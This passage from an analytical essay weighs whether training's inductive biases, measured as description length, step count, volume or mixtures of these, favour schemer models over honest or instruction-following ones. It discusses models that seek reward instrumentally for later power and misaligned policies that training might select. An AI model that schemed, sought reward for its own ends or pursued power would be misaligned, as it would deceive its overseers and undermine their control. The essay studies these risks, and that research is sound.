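The argument from numbers is undetermined on every measure because a number of goals is not a probability. With description length, we can at least turn the number into a probability by adding up the probabilities of the strings, but step count has no similar sum. If all the schemers fit under the cap, a list of a million schemer goals could stand for a million models or for one model with a million possible settings, and counting their steps doesn't show which.

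The parody is useful because we know its conclusion is false. Networks do generalise, so a measure that supports the parody can't be the only thing that guides training, which counts against step count. Volume does better, but not perfectly. In the networks that Pakman and colleagues studied, when data were scarce, gradient descent did far better on new images than the typical setting, so volume alone would lead us to expect more overfitting than there is.

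In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith asks how the parody's failure supports a conclusion about schemers. If training avoids overfitting because it prefers models with some property X, we need to know what X is and whether schemers have it. He notes that simplicity is an obvious candidate, but worries that schemers may have it too. The table supports this worry. If X is a short description, memorising the answers in the addition example takes thousands more bits than learning to add, while the schemer and the pointer model differ by perhaps a dozen bits, and either could be shorter. A preference strong enough to explain why networks learn to add could therefore favour either model.

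### Recent analyses of motivation

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model, from late 2025, mostly avoids the problem by predicting that a motivation will gain influence if the behaviour it produces leads training to select it. When the reward has flaws, a model that wants high reward may therefore be selected over one that follows its instructions. This comparison doesn't need a measure of simplicity, speed or volume, because the two models earn different scores.

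The three models in the worked example behave identically in training, so selection on behaviour can't separate them. For such ties, Mallen and Shlegeris list simplicity, the number of goals and speed as separate priors. This avoids equivocation, because an advantage for schemers on one prior isn't treated as an advantage on another. But the list alone doesn't rank the models. With r at 0, simplicity would favour the schemer and speed would favour the written-out goal, so we would need to know how strong each prior is.

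*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also starts from reward. It hypothesises that reinforcement learning makes models seek reward because tracking whatever the grader wants reliably scores highly under almost any reward function. This claim is about the range of reward functions, not the range of possible goals considered in the counting argument. The paper tests the hypothesis by changing what models believe about the grader and checking whether they become more sensitive to such beliefs as training progresses. The test concerns behaviour and requires no assumption about which goals are simple.

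However, the same paper allows that a model could seek reward either terminally, for its own sake, or instrumentally, as a means to something else. Some of the models that seek it instrumentally are schemers. A model that wants reward for its own sake and one that wants it for later power could respond to the grader in much the same way, and which one training selects would again depend on inductive bias.

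Researchers in singular learning theory keep to one measure more strictly. *Patterning* (2026) explains that when two solutions have equal loss, an idealised Bayesian learner's preference between them depends on the difference in their local learning coefficients multiplied by log n, where n is the number of examples. "Simpler" there always means a lower coefficient, which is a claim about volume. Inferring that the simpler solution is also a shorter program would require another premise.

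That formula is too coarse for the small differences in the worked example. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which relates the internal structure of programs to their learning coefficients, suggests that smaller terms in the full expression may matter a good deal when the learner is choosing between programs. Some of these terms are constants that don't grow with n. After a million examples, a difference of 0.5 in the coefficient amounts to about 10 bits. A 10-bit constant could cancel that difference, and a smaller one could cancel a schemer's seven-bit advantage. With enough data, a difference in coefficients outweighs the smaller terms, but when two solutions have the same coefficient, only the smaller terms distinguish them.

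Elliott and colleagues apply the same measure to alignment. They call a policy misaligned if its reward falls short of the best possible by more than an allowed amount, and show that their idealised learner can still select such a policy if its learning coefficient is low enough. They suggest this might happen with policies that are useful for many goals, such as gaining power. This differs from the usual argument about schemers, because the misaligned policy here earns less reward than the aligned one. Elliott and colleagues also don't show that power-seeking policies have low coefficients, and a policy's usefulness for many goals doesn't establish that its coefficient is low.

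### Mixing the measures

People who move between measures could reasonably argue that training may select for short descriptions, few steps and large volumes all at once, in which case an argument that mentions all three describes several real pressures. Hubinger says in his talk that simplicity and speed are both almost certainly part of deep learning's inductive bias.

A mixture can be a perfectly good measure, but its author has to define it and then use it at every step. Suppose that a model's total cost is

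bits + s × steps,

where s is the number of bits that one step is worth, and that each unit of cost halves the probability. With r at 0, the schemer comes first only if s is below 1.75. The written-out goal comes first only if s is above 1,986. Anywhere between those values, the pointer model wins. A mixture of the two measures can therefore select a model that neither measure would select alone, so we can't defend the simplicity argument or the speed objection just by saying that both pressures are real.

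How the learner combines simplicity and speed matters as much as the exchange rate between them. If the learner divides a model's probability by its number of steps instead of applying a fixed penalty in bits for each step, the schemer's lead over the pointer model falls from 128:1 to only about 94:1. With a penalty of three bits per step, the pointer model leads by 32:1. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* uses a simple exchange rate, but acknowledges in a footnote that the real trade-off probably won't separate so neatly. The trade-off may also vary with the architecture and the training setup.

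There may be no easy way to set the rate so that it favours honest models across different tasks. *Deception I ain't got time for that* warns that priors that reward several properties are hard to construct and analyse, since the properties may conflict. Shorter programs often take more steps, as in the search for prime factors. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes a similar difficulty for the reporters in "Eliciting latent knowledge". Unless it is very carefully adjusted, a prior that weighs computation against complexity could favour the human simulator over the direct translator, because there may be no limit to how large the translator grows.

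Adding volume to the mixture risks counting the same advantage twice. In the example with shared circuits, the schemer's seven-bit advantage in description length also gives it 128 times the volume of the pointer model. Treating these as separate advantages and multiplying them would give odds of 16,384 to 1. Those odds would be right only if training rewarded short descriptions beyond their contribution to volume. Bushnaq's derivation for programs contains no such extra reward, because the advantage of short programs comes entirely from their unused bits.

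A mixture also has to include reward. Carlsmith's "contributors to reward" frame does this by measuring simplicity and speed in units of reward. The three models in the example would then no longer tie, and we would want to know how much reward seven bits or four steps are worth. Hubinger has argued to him that comparing rewards with the inductive biases held fixed and comparing biases with the reward held fixed are two ways of looking at the same question, if the constants are right. Carlsmith isn't convinced that this makes the choice of approach unimportant. Even if Hubinger is correct, the arguments about schemers don't give these constants.

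Elliott and colleagues' formula, n × regret + λ log n, is a rare mixture with its constants filled in. It sets a definite rate between reward and volume, which changes during training. If the best policy earns 1 per episode, then after a million episodes a policy whose λ is lower by 1 can earn about 0.0014% less and still score as well under the formula. After 100 million episodes, it can earn only about 0.00002% less. Anyone who claims that training trades reward against volume in this way therefore has to specify how long the training lasts. They would also have to explain what program length and step count add, since neither appears in the formula.
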